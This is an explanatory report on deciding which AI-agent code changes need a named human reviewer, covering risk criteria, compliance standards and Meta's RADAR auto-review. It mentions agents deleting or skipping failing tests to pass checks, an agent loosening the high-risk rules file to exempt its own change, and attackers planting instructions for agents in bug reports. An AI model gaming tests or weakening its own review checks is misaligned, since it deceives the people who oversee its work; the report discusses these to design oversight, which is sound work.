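# Human approval of high-risk AI-proposed code changes: which merges to gate and how to keep the review queue manageable

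## What a merge approval is and what AI agents changed

A merge approval is a recorded decision to let a proposed change into the code that a software team shares. The team keeps that code in a repository, which stores every version of every file, and many teams require someone other than the author to read each change before it goes in. When people wrote all the changes, the number of changes grew roughly in step with the number of people who could read them. That is no longer true with AI coding agents, because one developer can run several at once, and each can take an instruction in ordinary language, edit the files, run the tests and submit the result. An organisation that uses agents has to decide which changes still need a named person's approval and how that person will find the time to read them.

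### From the agent's branch to production

Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets customers use the same discount code twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched. It edits three files there, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that must go through checks and review before it joins the shared code. (Meta's engineers call this a diff, Google's a changelist.)

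An AI agent's pull request may come from the agent's account or the developer's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) had to search for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex by branch name and for those from Anthropic's Claude Code by a co-author line in the description. A rule for AI-authored changes therefore can't rely on the submitter's name alone.

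Opening the pull request starts the required checks, automated test runs that must pass before the merge can go ahead. In the shop's case they all pass. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* explains why this is weaker evidence than it looks. Some agents get a failing check to pass by deleting the test or skipping the step. A worse problem is code that passes every legitimate test and is still wrong, for instance because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test exercises. In this example, the discount fix has that flaw, and any shop assistant can now reset any discount code. GitHub sells Copilot, which writes and reviews code, so it has an interest in the remedies it recommends, but it has little to gain from publicizing these faults.

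Branch protection can keep the flawed fix out of the shared code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) describes these settings as repository-level policies that can require reviews, require passing checks and restrict who may merge. Administrators can bypass them unless the rules explicitly include administrators. A file in the repository may also list code owners, the people or teams who must approve changes to certain files. If the shop lists its payments team as owner of the discount code, and branch protection enforces the list, the pull request faces an approval gate, meaning it can't be merged without that team's approval. But any member of the team can approve, so no particular person is responsible for doing it. A named reviewer is one identified person who answers for the decision.

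The reviewer can comment, ask for changes (which sends the work back to the agent) or approve. After approval, the merge adds the change to the shared code. A person may do the merge, or a bot may do it once the conditions are met. Deployment, which puts the new version on the machines that serve customers, can follow within minutes or wait for a scheduled release. If the flaw is discovered after that, the team can revert the change, which means making a later change that undoes it. But a revert restores only the code. It can't recover money the shop has paid out or undo a leak of customer data, which is the basic reason to want some approvals before the merge.

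### What approval is for

The obvious purpose of a merge approval is to find defects. A reviewer can catch what the tests miss because she knows things the repository doesn't contain, such as which part of the system failed last winter and why. Reviewers also miss many defects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached production. Anthropic is the vendor of the automated reviewer, and it gives this figure without a count of the false alarms the tool would have raised.

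Approval is also meant to make someone answerable. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a specific change, from accountability, the responsibility for the code after it is merged. When a repository rule completes a merge, a team can remain accountable for code that nobody endorsed. Naming a reviewer assigns both endorsement and accountability to the same person, at least formally.

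The third purpose is to spread knowledge of the code, so that more than one person can repair it. This matters more when agents write the code. A developer who wrote the discount fix by hand understood it before review began. One Anthropic employee said this spring that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. With agent-written code, it may be that nobody follows the logic all the way through, or that the reviewer is the first person to do so.

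Code review used to take more work. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspection, in which a small group with fixed roles studied the code in advance, met to go through it, logged the defects and checked the corrections. This took many hours and required everyone to be in one place. Open-source contributors, who rarely shared a building, sent patches and comments by email. Web tools then turned that exchange into the pull request, which one or two colleagues read when they have time, without the preparation that inspection required. This lighter review is only as good as the individual reviewer's attention, so it handles a surge in volume poorly.

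### How much more code there is

Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It calls the count conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company put the share above 90% of contributions for September 2026 in the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". The 90% may therefore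 not measure the same thing as the 80%.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in 2024. That share rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), describes the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but does not explain what approval involved. Outside these firms, the last reported shares were lower. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, though that figure is now old.

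The share of code written by AI doesn't show how long the review queue is, however. A company could move from 25% to 75% AI-written code and merge no more than before. Volume per engineer is a better measure of the load on reviewers, because the engineers who submit changes also review them. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times, but for the average volume "contributed" per engineer. The jump in one quarter is so steep that the change of measure probably accounts for part of it. Either increase would make it hard to require that someone read every change. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024, and reading time grows with the number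 of lines, eight times the volume would take four hours a day and 45 times would take more than 22.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. GitHub describes the same strain across its customers and reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent. Meta has also reported growth in code volume. At one company, the load on each reviewer doubled.

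It is much less clear whether agents' code is also worse. GitHub cites a January 2026 study that found more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) in agents' changes than in people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects, and found the agents' changes about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. But all of these changes had already been accepted, so the comparison can't show what would happen without review. Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in an interview reported in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* that engineers submitted 30% more changes in the four weeks after the company launched Argon, which Mint describes as an internal coding agent, while rollbacks (Google's word for reverts) fell by a third. Some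 faults take longer than four weeks to surface, and Mint notes that the figures alone don't establish how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### Who opens, reviews and merges agents' changes

Company statements omit who merges the code, but public projects keep a record, which Chung and Hassan used. They took 33,600 pull requests by five agent tools from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub projects, using only projects starred by more than 100 users. They dropped 15 pull requests with no recorded commit (a saved set of edits) and 4,000 with no recorded merge or closure. For each of the remaining 29,585, they rebuilt the sequence of events and labelled the account behind the first commit and the one that carried out the merge as human or agent. An account counted as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or if its name contained a string such as "bot" or "devin". This test could mislabel a person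 with the user name "talbot" as an agent, but they put the error rate at 0.36%.

Agents started at least 96% of the changes from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while human accounts made the first commit in at least 95.6% of those from OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Part of this difference may only reflect whose account each tool works under, since Codex's involvement can be identified by the branch name.

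Review rates varied more. Some 90.3% of Copilot's changes entered a review phase, against 52.2% of Devin's and 51.3% of Cursor's, while 76.5% of the changes from OpenAI's tools went straight to an outcome with no recorded review. Even the high figures don't show how many changes were read carefully, because a request for review put a change in the review phase whether or not anyone responded, and a thirty-second "looks good to me" looks the same in these logs as a careful reading. The projects' own rules also matter, as the contrast in review partly reversed in 34 repositories where both groups of tools were in use.

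People still performed almost all merges. Automation performed 54, or 0.24%. In 33 of those, a bot merged the change after a person had completed a review. The other 21 had no recorded review and were 0.07% of all changes in the study, or about 0.09% of the merged ones. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on autonomous merging, because a developer may have switched on auto-merge in advance, and only the bot would appear in the log.

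Most of their percentages agree with their counts. One that doesn't is the ceiling of 0.1% per tool that they give for changes which an agent started and automation merged:

| Tool | Changes studied | Agent-started, merged by automation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tools | 20,857 | 5 | 0.02% |
| Devin | 4,229 | 5 | 0.12% |
| Copilot | 2,862 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Cursor | 1,299 | 2 | 0.15% |
| Claude Code | 338 | 0 | 0% |

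Devin and Cursor exceed the ceiling. This error does not change the finding, because the five tools together stay under the ceiling (14 of 29,585, or 0.05%) and the counts are so small that one merge more or less would change Cursor's rate by half. Chung and Hassan also state that 94% of the changes date from the second and third quarters of 2025, but their own quarterly figures add up to 91.9%.

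The dates are a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because mid-2025 comes before most of the growth in volume described above. The sample also covers popular public projects rather than companies, and it lost 42.4% of Copilot's pull requests, mostly long and busy ones whose final events were cut off during data collection. When a human account both starts and merges a change, it can be the same person, who asked for the code and merged it without a second reader. On this evidence, I would not equate a human merge with a human review.

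### Two errors

Chung and Hassan suggest auto-merge for low-risk, well-tested changes and human approval for high-risk ones. They did not measure defects, so their data can't show where to draw the line between the two. Wherever it is drawn, some harmful changes will merge automatically, and some harmless ones will wait and take up a reviewer's time. Waiting can also do harm, since the delayed change may fix a security hole.

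Sending more changes to review means fewer harmful ones skip it, but more harmless ones have to wait. In a hypothetical example, a team receives 1,000 changes a week, of which ten would do harm. It sends 200 to a reviewer, including eight of the harmful ones, so two harmful changes skip review and 192 harmless ones wait. At fifteen minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours. If the team expands review to 500 changes and this includes a ninth harmful one, the reviews take 125 hours, which is 75 more hours a week to review one more harmful change.

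The reviewer still has to notice the harmful change. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they read, the narrow gate stops four of the ten. If the wide gate's extra load makes them skim and catch only 40%, it stops 3.6 on average, despite requiring two and a half times as much reading.

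## Deciding which changes need a named reviewer

Requiring a named reviewer for a few changes works only if those include most of the harmful ones. Nobody can tell in advance which changes will be harmful, so a team has to sort them by what would happen if they were wrong.

### Four questions to ask of a change

Whether a change needs a named reviewer should depend first on how much harm it could do. That depends far more on what the code controls than on how hard the edit looks. A mistake in a two-line change to the refund calculation can cost an online shop more than a mistake in a new 2,000-line sales report.

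The next question is whether the team can undo the change, including its effects on anything the code touched. Reverting the code will fix a wrong colour but won't restore deleted orders.

Whether a change needs a named reviewer depends partly on whether tests or monitoring would reveal a fault before it does more damage than the team can repair. If the checkout page stops loading, the sales graph drops within minutes. A missing permission check, like the one in the discount fix, causes no such drop, and the team may not find out for months.

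Whether a change needs a named reviewer depends partly on who could exploit a fault in it. Customers trigger an ordinary bug only by accident, but an attacker looks for a fault and exploits it as often as possible, so a fault isn't safe just because customers rarely trigger it. When an agent writes the change, an attacker may even influence the code by planting instructions in a bug report or web page that the agent reads.

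A simple way to combine the answers is to require a named reviewer when the harm could be serious and at least one of the other three answers is bad. If the harm is small, the other answers hardly matter. If the harm could be serious, but the team would see it within minutes and could undo it fully, and nobody would gain from it, releasing the change to 1% of customers first is probably better protection than a reviewer.

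Small risks can also add up. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is the rulebook for organisations that handle payment cards. Its guidance notes that several low- or medium-risk vulnerabilities on the same system can together pose a high or critical risk. The same is true of code changes, which is a reason to ask the questions of the whole piece of work when an agent has split it into ten pull requests.

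Here is how the answers might come out for the shop:

| Change | Harm if wrong | Can the team undo it? | Would tests or monitoring show it in time? | Who could exploit it? | Named reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New password-reset rule (authentication) | Strangers get into accounts | The code, but not a leak | Unlikely, since real customers can still log in | Anyone online | Yes |
| Refund calculation (payments) | The shop pays out too much | Partly, as some money won't come back | Often only when someone does the accounts | Customers and staff | Yes |
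| Data migration that deletes an old column | Lost order records | Only from a backup, without the newest orders | Perhaps not until someone needs the records | Few people | Yes |
| New package in the dependency file | Outside code runs with the shop's access | The package, but not stolen passwords | Rarely | Whoever controls the package | Yes |
| Test configuration that skips a failing test | Later faults merge unseen | The setting, but not the effects of those faults | No, because the alarm is off | Anyone with a bad change to hide | Yes |
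| Release script with access to live servers | A fault or an intruder reaches every server | The script, but not the intrusion | Sometimes | Anyone who can edit the script | Yes |
| File that defines what counts as high-risk | Any later change can skip review | The file, but not what slipped through | No | Anyone with a bad change to hide | Yes |
| Instructions that coding agents read | Agents repeat one mistake in many changes | The text, but each change needs its own repair | Slowly | Anyone who can edit the text | Yes |
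| Server time-out setting | Checkout fails | Yes, in minutes | Yes, if the release is gradual | Hardly anyone | Only if the release isn't gradual |
| Interface text on a button | Confused customers | Yes | Yes, everyone can see it | Hardly anyone | No |

The same kind of change may need a named reviewer in one setting but not in another. Interface text needs one if it states a price or asks for consent to share data, because a customer may rely on it. A time-out setting is more likely to need one in a hospital's alarm system than in a shop's software.

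The rows on test configuration and the high-risk file are easy to overlook because neither change does any harm by itself, but each weakens the protection against other changes. The check that sorts changes should read the version of the high-risk file already in the shared code. If it reads the version in the pull request, an agent can relax the rule and take advantage of that in the same merge.

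### Writing the answers into a rule

At 1,000 changes a week, nobody can answer four questions about each one by hand, so the team has to turn its answers into a rule that the repository can apply automatically.

Most teams can start with file paths, listing their login, payments, migration and release folders in the code owners file. The list is easy to check, and it applies however an agent describes its change. But an edit outside the listed folders can still affect the code inside them. Suppose the payments code uses a rounding function stored in a general utilities folder. An agent tidying that folder could change how the function rounds and make every invoice slightly wrong, and the payments team wouldn't be asked to review the change because no payments file was edited. Agents also create new folders, which have no owner until somebody lists them, so changes to unlisted paths should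 go to a reviewer by default.

A rule can instead depend on the type of change. Camunda, which sells software for automating business processes, publishes such a rule for one team in *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*. Another person must review every pull request by default, but an AI review is enough for "low-risk" ones. Camunda lists these as linear fixes to automated build jobs and release processes, configuration changes, documentation updates, tweaks to internal tools, and fixes for errors and typos.

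The default is sound because a change that fits no category waits for a person. The list of exceptions is more doubtful, since a configuration change can switch off a login check and a "fix" to a build job can be the skipped test from the table. Camunda limits the exceptions to changes that need no deeper context or risk assessment. That limit helps if a person decides whether a change qualifies, but a program that reads only the category would let both of these changes through.

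A change's category also depends on how its author describes it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,293 security-related pull requests written by agents and found that agents often add or extend login and permission code as part of a broader feature, without presenting it as a security change. A rule that gates "security changes" based on their label would miss these, so it is safer to let a label add a gate but never remove one.

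Size is more useful as a reason to send a change back for splitting than as a reason to skip review. A computer can measure it exactly, large changes are harder to review, and size has some connection with risk. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, agents' security changes touched 30.3 files on average, against 15.4 for their other changes. But small changes can also be dangerous. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" takes one character and can let a customer withdraw more than their balance. Siddiq and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how many security changes a size rule would miss. Of 1,130 security pull requests that projects had merged or closed, 125 had descriptions in the shortest third, under 36 words, so a rule that exempted pull requests with descriptions that short would have let through about one in nine.

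A team can require approval when any one of these rules applies, perhaps with a machine-learned risk score for changes that the rules can't separate. Each added rule lengthens the queue, so the team should support it with an example of a harmful change that the existing rules would have missed.

### Should AI authorship require approval?

The remaining option is to gate a change based on who or what wrote it. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, though the company denies it.

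On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss recent outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises a Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, though that reference was deleted before the meeting.

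Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames systems that let a user's error spread too far and calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the tool's inaccurate advice.

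The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, said the meeting was partly meant to introduce the sign-off. Amazon may have proposed the rule and never adopted it, but the public record doesn't settle this.

If Amazon's account is right, the reported rule might well have missed the one incident that involved AI, because a person acted on the tool's advice and none of the code was AI-written. It is unclear whether a change counts as "AI-assisted" when an engineer has only asked an AI tool a question, and no repository setting can detect such a question.

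Journalists reported other measures at Amazon that depend on which system is being changed. Roytburg reports that CNBC quoted Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day reset that required two reviews and written documentation before deployment to 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Amazon's denial concerns only engineers using AI tools, so it doesn't conflict with either report. Amazon also says it added mandatory peer review for production access after a separate incident at AWS, its cloud business. That requirement also depends on which systems someone can access.

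#### Are AI-written changes worse?

A rule based on authorship would make more sense if AI-written changes did more harm than human ones of the same kind. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged changes and found no such difference. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* cites Veracode, which sells code-security tools, as finding that 45% of AI-generated code contains security vulnerabilities. The article gives no figure for human code, so the 45% can't show that AI code is worse.

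Reviewers do turn down more of it. Siddiq and colleagues worked with AIDev, the collection of GitHub pull requests that Chung and Hassan also used, and compared agents' changes with people's:

| Author | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% |

Agents' security changes also took longer, with a median of 3.92 hours compared with about seven minutes for their other changes. They drew an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0 for the others. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as reviewers taking extra care with agents' security changes.

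Their breakdown by size weakens that reading. Among agents' pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, projects merged security changes slightly more often than others, but the differences could be due to chance. Only in the longest third, which contained most of the security changes, did projects merge them less often (53.4%, against 60.2% for other changes). The breakdown covers only agents' work, so size may also explain some of the 17.7-point gap between agents and people on security changes.

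Rejection is also a poor measure of faults. A maintainer may close a correct change because nobody asked for it, or merge a faulty one because it looks fine. Siddiq and colleagues also cite Watanabe and colleagues' study of Claude Code's pull requests in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human-written ones, but the shares merged without revision were closer, at 54.9% and 58.5%.

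Independent oversight is a better argument for the rule. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent changes, compared with 57.6% of human ones. They suggest that maintainers investigate these cases and enforce approval by a third party. These shares overstate how much code went unreviewed, because a colleague can review a change before its submitter merges it. OpenAI's Codex also accounts for 65% of the agent changes, so the agent figure partly reflects how people use one tool. If self-merging is a problem, it also affects more than half of merged human changes.

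#### What an authorship rule would cost

In the earlier example, the narrow gate sent 200 of 1,000 weekly changes to a reviewer, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Suppose agents write 75% of that team's changes, and theirs are as likely to do harm as people's. A rule that gates all AI-authored changes would send 750 to review, including 7.5 of the harmful ones on average. Reviewers would spend 187.5 hours a week reading instead of 50 and see slightly fewer harmful changes. Agents' changes would have to be a third more likely than people's to do harm for this rule to match the narrow gate's eight.

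The rule would also encourage developers to hide their use of AI, which is easy when the agent works under the developer's own account. For these reasons, AI authorship alone is a poor trigger for approval, but it should still affect who may approve. If a developer instructs an agent and then approves the result, at most one person has read the change, and that person wanted it to work. For any high-risk change, the team should treat the developer who gave the instructions as the author and require someone else's approval. The team can also require approval for every change from a new agent for a few weeks, until the team has some record of that agent's mistakes.

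### What the compliance standards require

The three standards that come up most often either don't require two people to review every change or require it only of organisations that opt in. Teams sometimes reject all auto-merge because they believe an auditor requires two reviewers for every change.

SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show to business customers. The auditor assesses the company against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, a company should authorize, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. The criterion therefore includes approval, but it doesn't require a second engineer to read every pull request.

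The stricter reading comes from the "points of focus", notes published with the criteria. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes segregation of duties as critical, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, says that a company can satisfy a criterion without controls for every point of focus. According to Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria.

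Auditors often hold a company to its own description of its controls. If the description says that two people review every change, the auditor will test for that and count every auto-merge as a failure. A company that wants to auto-merge low-risk changes should first rewrite the description to say which changes qualify, who approved that rule and which automated checks replace the human reviewer. It should get the auditor's agreement beforehand, because auditors differ in how much weight they give to segregation of duties.

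PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3 calls for code review before release, which can be manual, automated or both, according to the text reproduced by WithPCI, an unofficial guide. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* quotes requirement 6.2.3.1 as applying only "if manual code reviews are performed" before release to production. In that case, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know code-review techniques and secure coding, and management must approve the change before release.

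Oddly, an organisation that relies on automated review can comply with this requirement without a second person, while one that adds human review may need three people. The standard accepts anyone with formal responsibility for releases as "management", except the change's author or reviewer.

The belief that PCI DSS always requires a second person to review code comes from older wording, on which Stanford University bases a policy. That wording listed review by someone other than the author among its conditions and let organisations do the reviews manually or automatically. *Code Reviews*, a guide by the compliance company SecurityMetrics, still cites Requirement 6.3.2 for review by a second person. In version 4.0.1, which became the only active version at the end of 2024, Requirement 6.3.2 covers keeping an inventory of software.

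SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to users. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for how an organisation manages its code. Level 3 requires the organisation to enforce the controls it has chosen, and only Level 4 requires two people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

At Level 4, a "trusted person" must be a human, so neither an agent's authorship nor an AI review counts towards the two trusted people required. If a developer submits the agent's work, one other person has to review it, but if the agent submits it from its own account, two people do. Approval applies to the final version, so any edit the agent makes after approval also needs review.

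Level 4 allows auto-merge only in narrow cases. An organisation may grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", but only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's example is Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating packages. A coding agent that follows one developer's instructions fits that description poorly, even if no single developer can alter the agent's program.

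### Choosing the person

The guidance attached to Requirement 6.2.3.1 describes code review as tiring. It advises giving reviewers small amounts of code from applications they know and monitoring their overall workload, which is sensible even for organisations that don't handle payment cards.

Repository history has become a less reliable guide to who knows the code. Whoever had written most of a file usually understood it, but when agents write most of it, the history may list a developer who gave the instructions and never read the result closely. Someone who has repaired the code during an outage, or can explain from memory what would break if a given check were removed, is more likely to understand it. For a login change, the reviewer also needs to know how attackers work. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, the change needs two reviewers, each responsible for a stated part.

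The reviewer also needs time for the work. If the two engineers who know the system best do 60% of the narrow gate's 50 hours of weekly review, each spends 15 hours a week on it, on top of a normal job. Ten people sharing the work equally would spend five hours each. Amazon's reported rule would have had the same weakness, because senior engineers would have had to review even minor changes.

Relying on two experts also makes the organisation fragile, because when one is on holiday, the queue either stops or moves to someone who approves code they don't understand. Every high-risk area therefore needs a deputy who can do the review properly. Deputies should train by reviewing alongside the expert for several weeks and then taking over the routine changes. The deputy should step in when a change has waited for a fixed time, say four working hours, and whenever the usual reviewer gave the agent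 its instructions.

Repository settings may not enforce the named-reviewer requirement, especially when the code owner is a whole team. A team that wants one person to be accountable for the decision can list individuals as code owners for its most sensitive files, or add a required check that the approver is the assigned reviewer or deputy.

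## Scoring a change's risk and setting the threshold

A rule based on file paths treats every change in a folder alike. Meta used to freeze parts of its code before busy periods such as Black Friday, blocking every change to paths its experts had listed as risky. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the list reflected the experts' impressions, needed ongoing updates, and blocked changes that only edited a comment. Meta replaced it with the Diff Risk Score, an automated estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, the score allowed engineers to merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. The company describes the production impact as "minimal" but gives no count of incidents.

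### How past incidents become a score

To build a score, a team marks which past changes caused incidents. Abreu and colleagues used 855,282 changes from one part of Meta, from January 2022 to May 2023. Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a severe fault that affected users. Meta's first score was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a change a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Its engineers kept about a dozen of nearly 100 candidate facts, including the number of files the change touches, their complexity, whether any of them figured in an earlier incident, and how many changes the author has merged before.

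The regression doesn't use the code itself, so it can flag a harmless comment in a file with a bad history and miss a dangerous line in a file with a clean one. Abreu and colleagues therefore also trained a language model on the same marked changes. Its input is the change's title, the author's test plan and the edited code, and it predicts a single character, 1 if the change will cause an incident or 0 if it won't. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1.

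They tested both methods on about 181,000 later changes, with 305 incidents among them. The table shows how many of those incidents came from the changes that each method ranked as riskiest:

| Changes gated | Incidents a random choice would include | Regression | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

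A general-purpose language model can score each change's risk for a team with no record of incidents, but Abreu and colleagues decided against using one because it lacks an overall measure of risk and may give the same score to two changes that differ greatly in danger. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, compared a language model with other methods on 2,980 changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, 149 of which had caused incidents. Their best method, which combined many small decision trees and used 28 measurements of each change, found 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six worked examples, found 77.9%, but only 15.7% of its flags were correct. At those rates, the decision trees would flag about 127 changes and Claude about 740 to find nearly the same number of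 risky ones.

The 92.6% is probably higher than a team would see in practice. Kurup and colleagues did not split their data by date, so the method could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. Newer language models may also narrow the gap, since only 13.7% of the flags from the older Sonnet 3.7 were correct. The study supports the earlier doubts about size as a measure of risk. Decision trees using only the amount of code changed found 60.8% of the risky changes, and 54.1% of their flags were correct, compared with 77.8% and 85.3% for trees using only the code's structure and complexity.

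Researchers were trying to predict defects long before coding agents existed. The first models estimated which files or modules would contain faults. In 2000 Mockus and Weiss published a model that predicted the risk of individual changes, and in 2008 Kim and colleagues trained one to classify changes as clean or buggy. Researchers commonly label changes with an algorithm called SZZ. *KG-Commit* (2026) explains that SZZ starts from a bug fix and traces back to the change that probably introduced the bug. It often identifies the wrong change. At Meta, experts identify the change behind each incident by hand, so the company's risk score is based on cleaner data than most published models have had.

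A risk score can predict only what its training labels measure. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 agent-written pull requests, labelled by how many reviews and comments each one drew. The 20% that the model ranked highest contained 69% of those that took the most review effort. A manager could use this ranking to plan reviewers' time, but it would be a poor guide to harm, because a long argument about naming counts as high effort, while a one-character mistake in a payment limit may draw no comment.

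### How RADAR decides what can merge without a reviewer

Meta (2022) wrote of its own code, "Every diff must be reviewed, without exception." Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* why the company gave up that rule. Over one year, the number of significant lines in the average change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. If the two increases multiply, each developer produces about 3.1 times as many lines for colleagues to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

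Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is a series of filters that a change must pass to merge without human review. A change that fails any filter goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first routes changes from human accounts and bots separately, then sorts the bot changes by source. A deterministic codemod, a program that makes one fixed mechanical edit across the codebase, needs approval only once. After that, its changes skip both the risk score and the language-model reviewer. If a codemod uses a language model to write its edits, each result may differ, so every change goes through the filters. Changes from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, also go through the filters. RACER works from runbooks, which are saved prompts that each describe one kind of task, such as removing unused code.

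A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum, but it matters a great deal, because a source that has merged n changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A clean record over 100 changes is therefore compatible with a rate of 3%. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction*, put the rate for all Meta's changes at about two in a thousand, so a runbook would need about 1,500 merges without an incident to show that it is no worse than average. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day.

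Regardless of where a change comes from, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the US law on financial reporting) and code that already requires extra reviews. A denylist blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Meta also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that no agent changes the test infrastructure without human review.

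The next filter is the Diff Risk Score. Meta states its thresholds as percentiles, so at P20 only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify.

| Source of the change | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No score needed |
| Runbook on the list of trusted runbooks | P50 |
| Other AI sources | P20 |
| Human account | P5 |

People face the strictest threshold because a person's next change could be anything, and an AI tool may have written it, whereas a trusted runbook repeats one narrow task. Each part of the company can also choose its own settings. One part has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the score hardly filters their changes, which leaves the decision mostly to the language-model reviewer.

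That reviewer reads the change and classifies each part as safe or risky. Safe parts include formatting, documentation, new tests and the removal of unused code. Risky parts include logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes. The reviewer can approve the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be harmless. Without that data, the confidence score is hard to interpret, for the same reason that Abreu and colleagues distrusted scores from a prompted model.

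After deterministic validation, the last automated stage, an approved bot change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time. The delay protects the code only if someone is assigned to check these changes. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, or skip that review if the change meets a stricter test.

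### What RADAR's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%). Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

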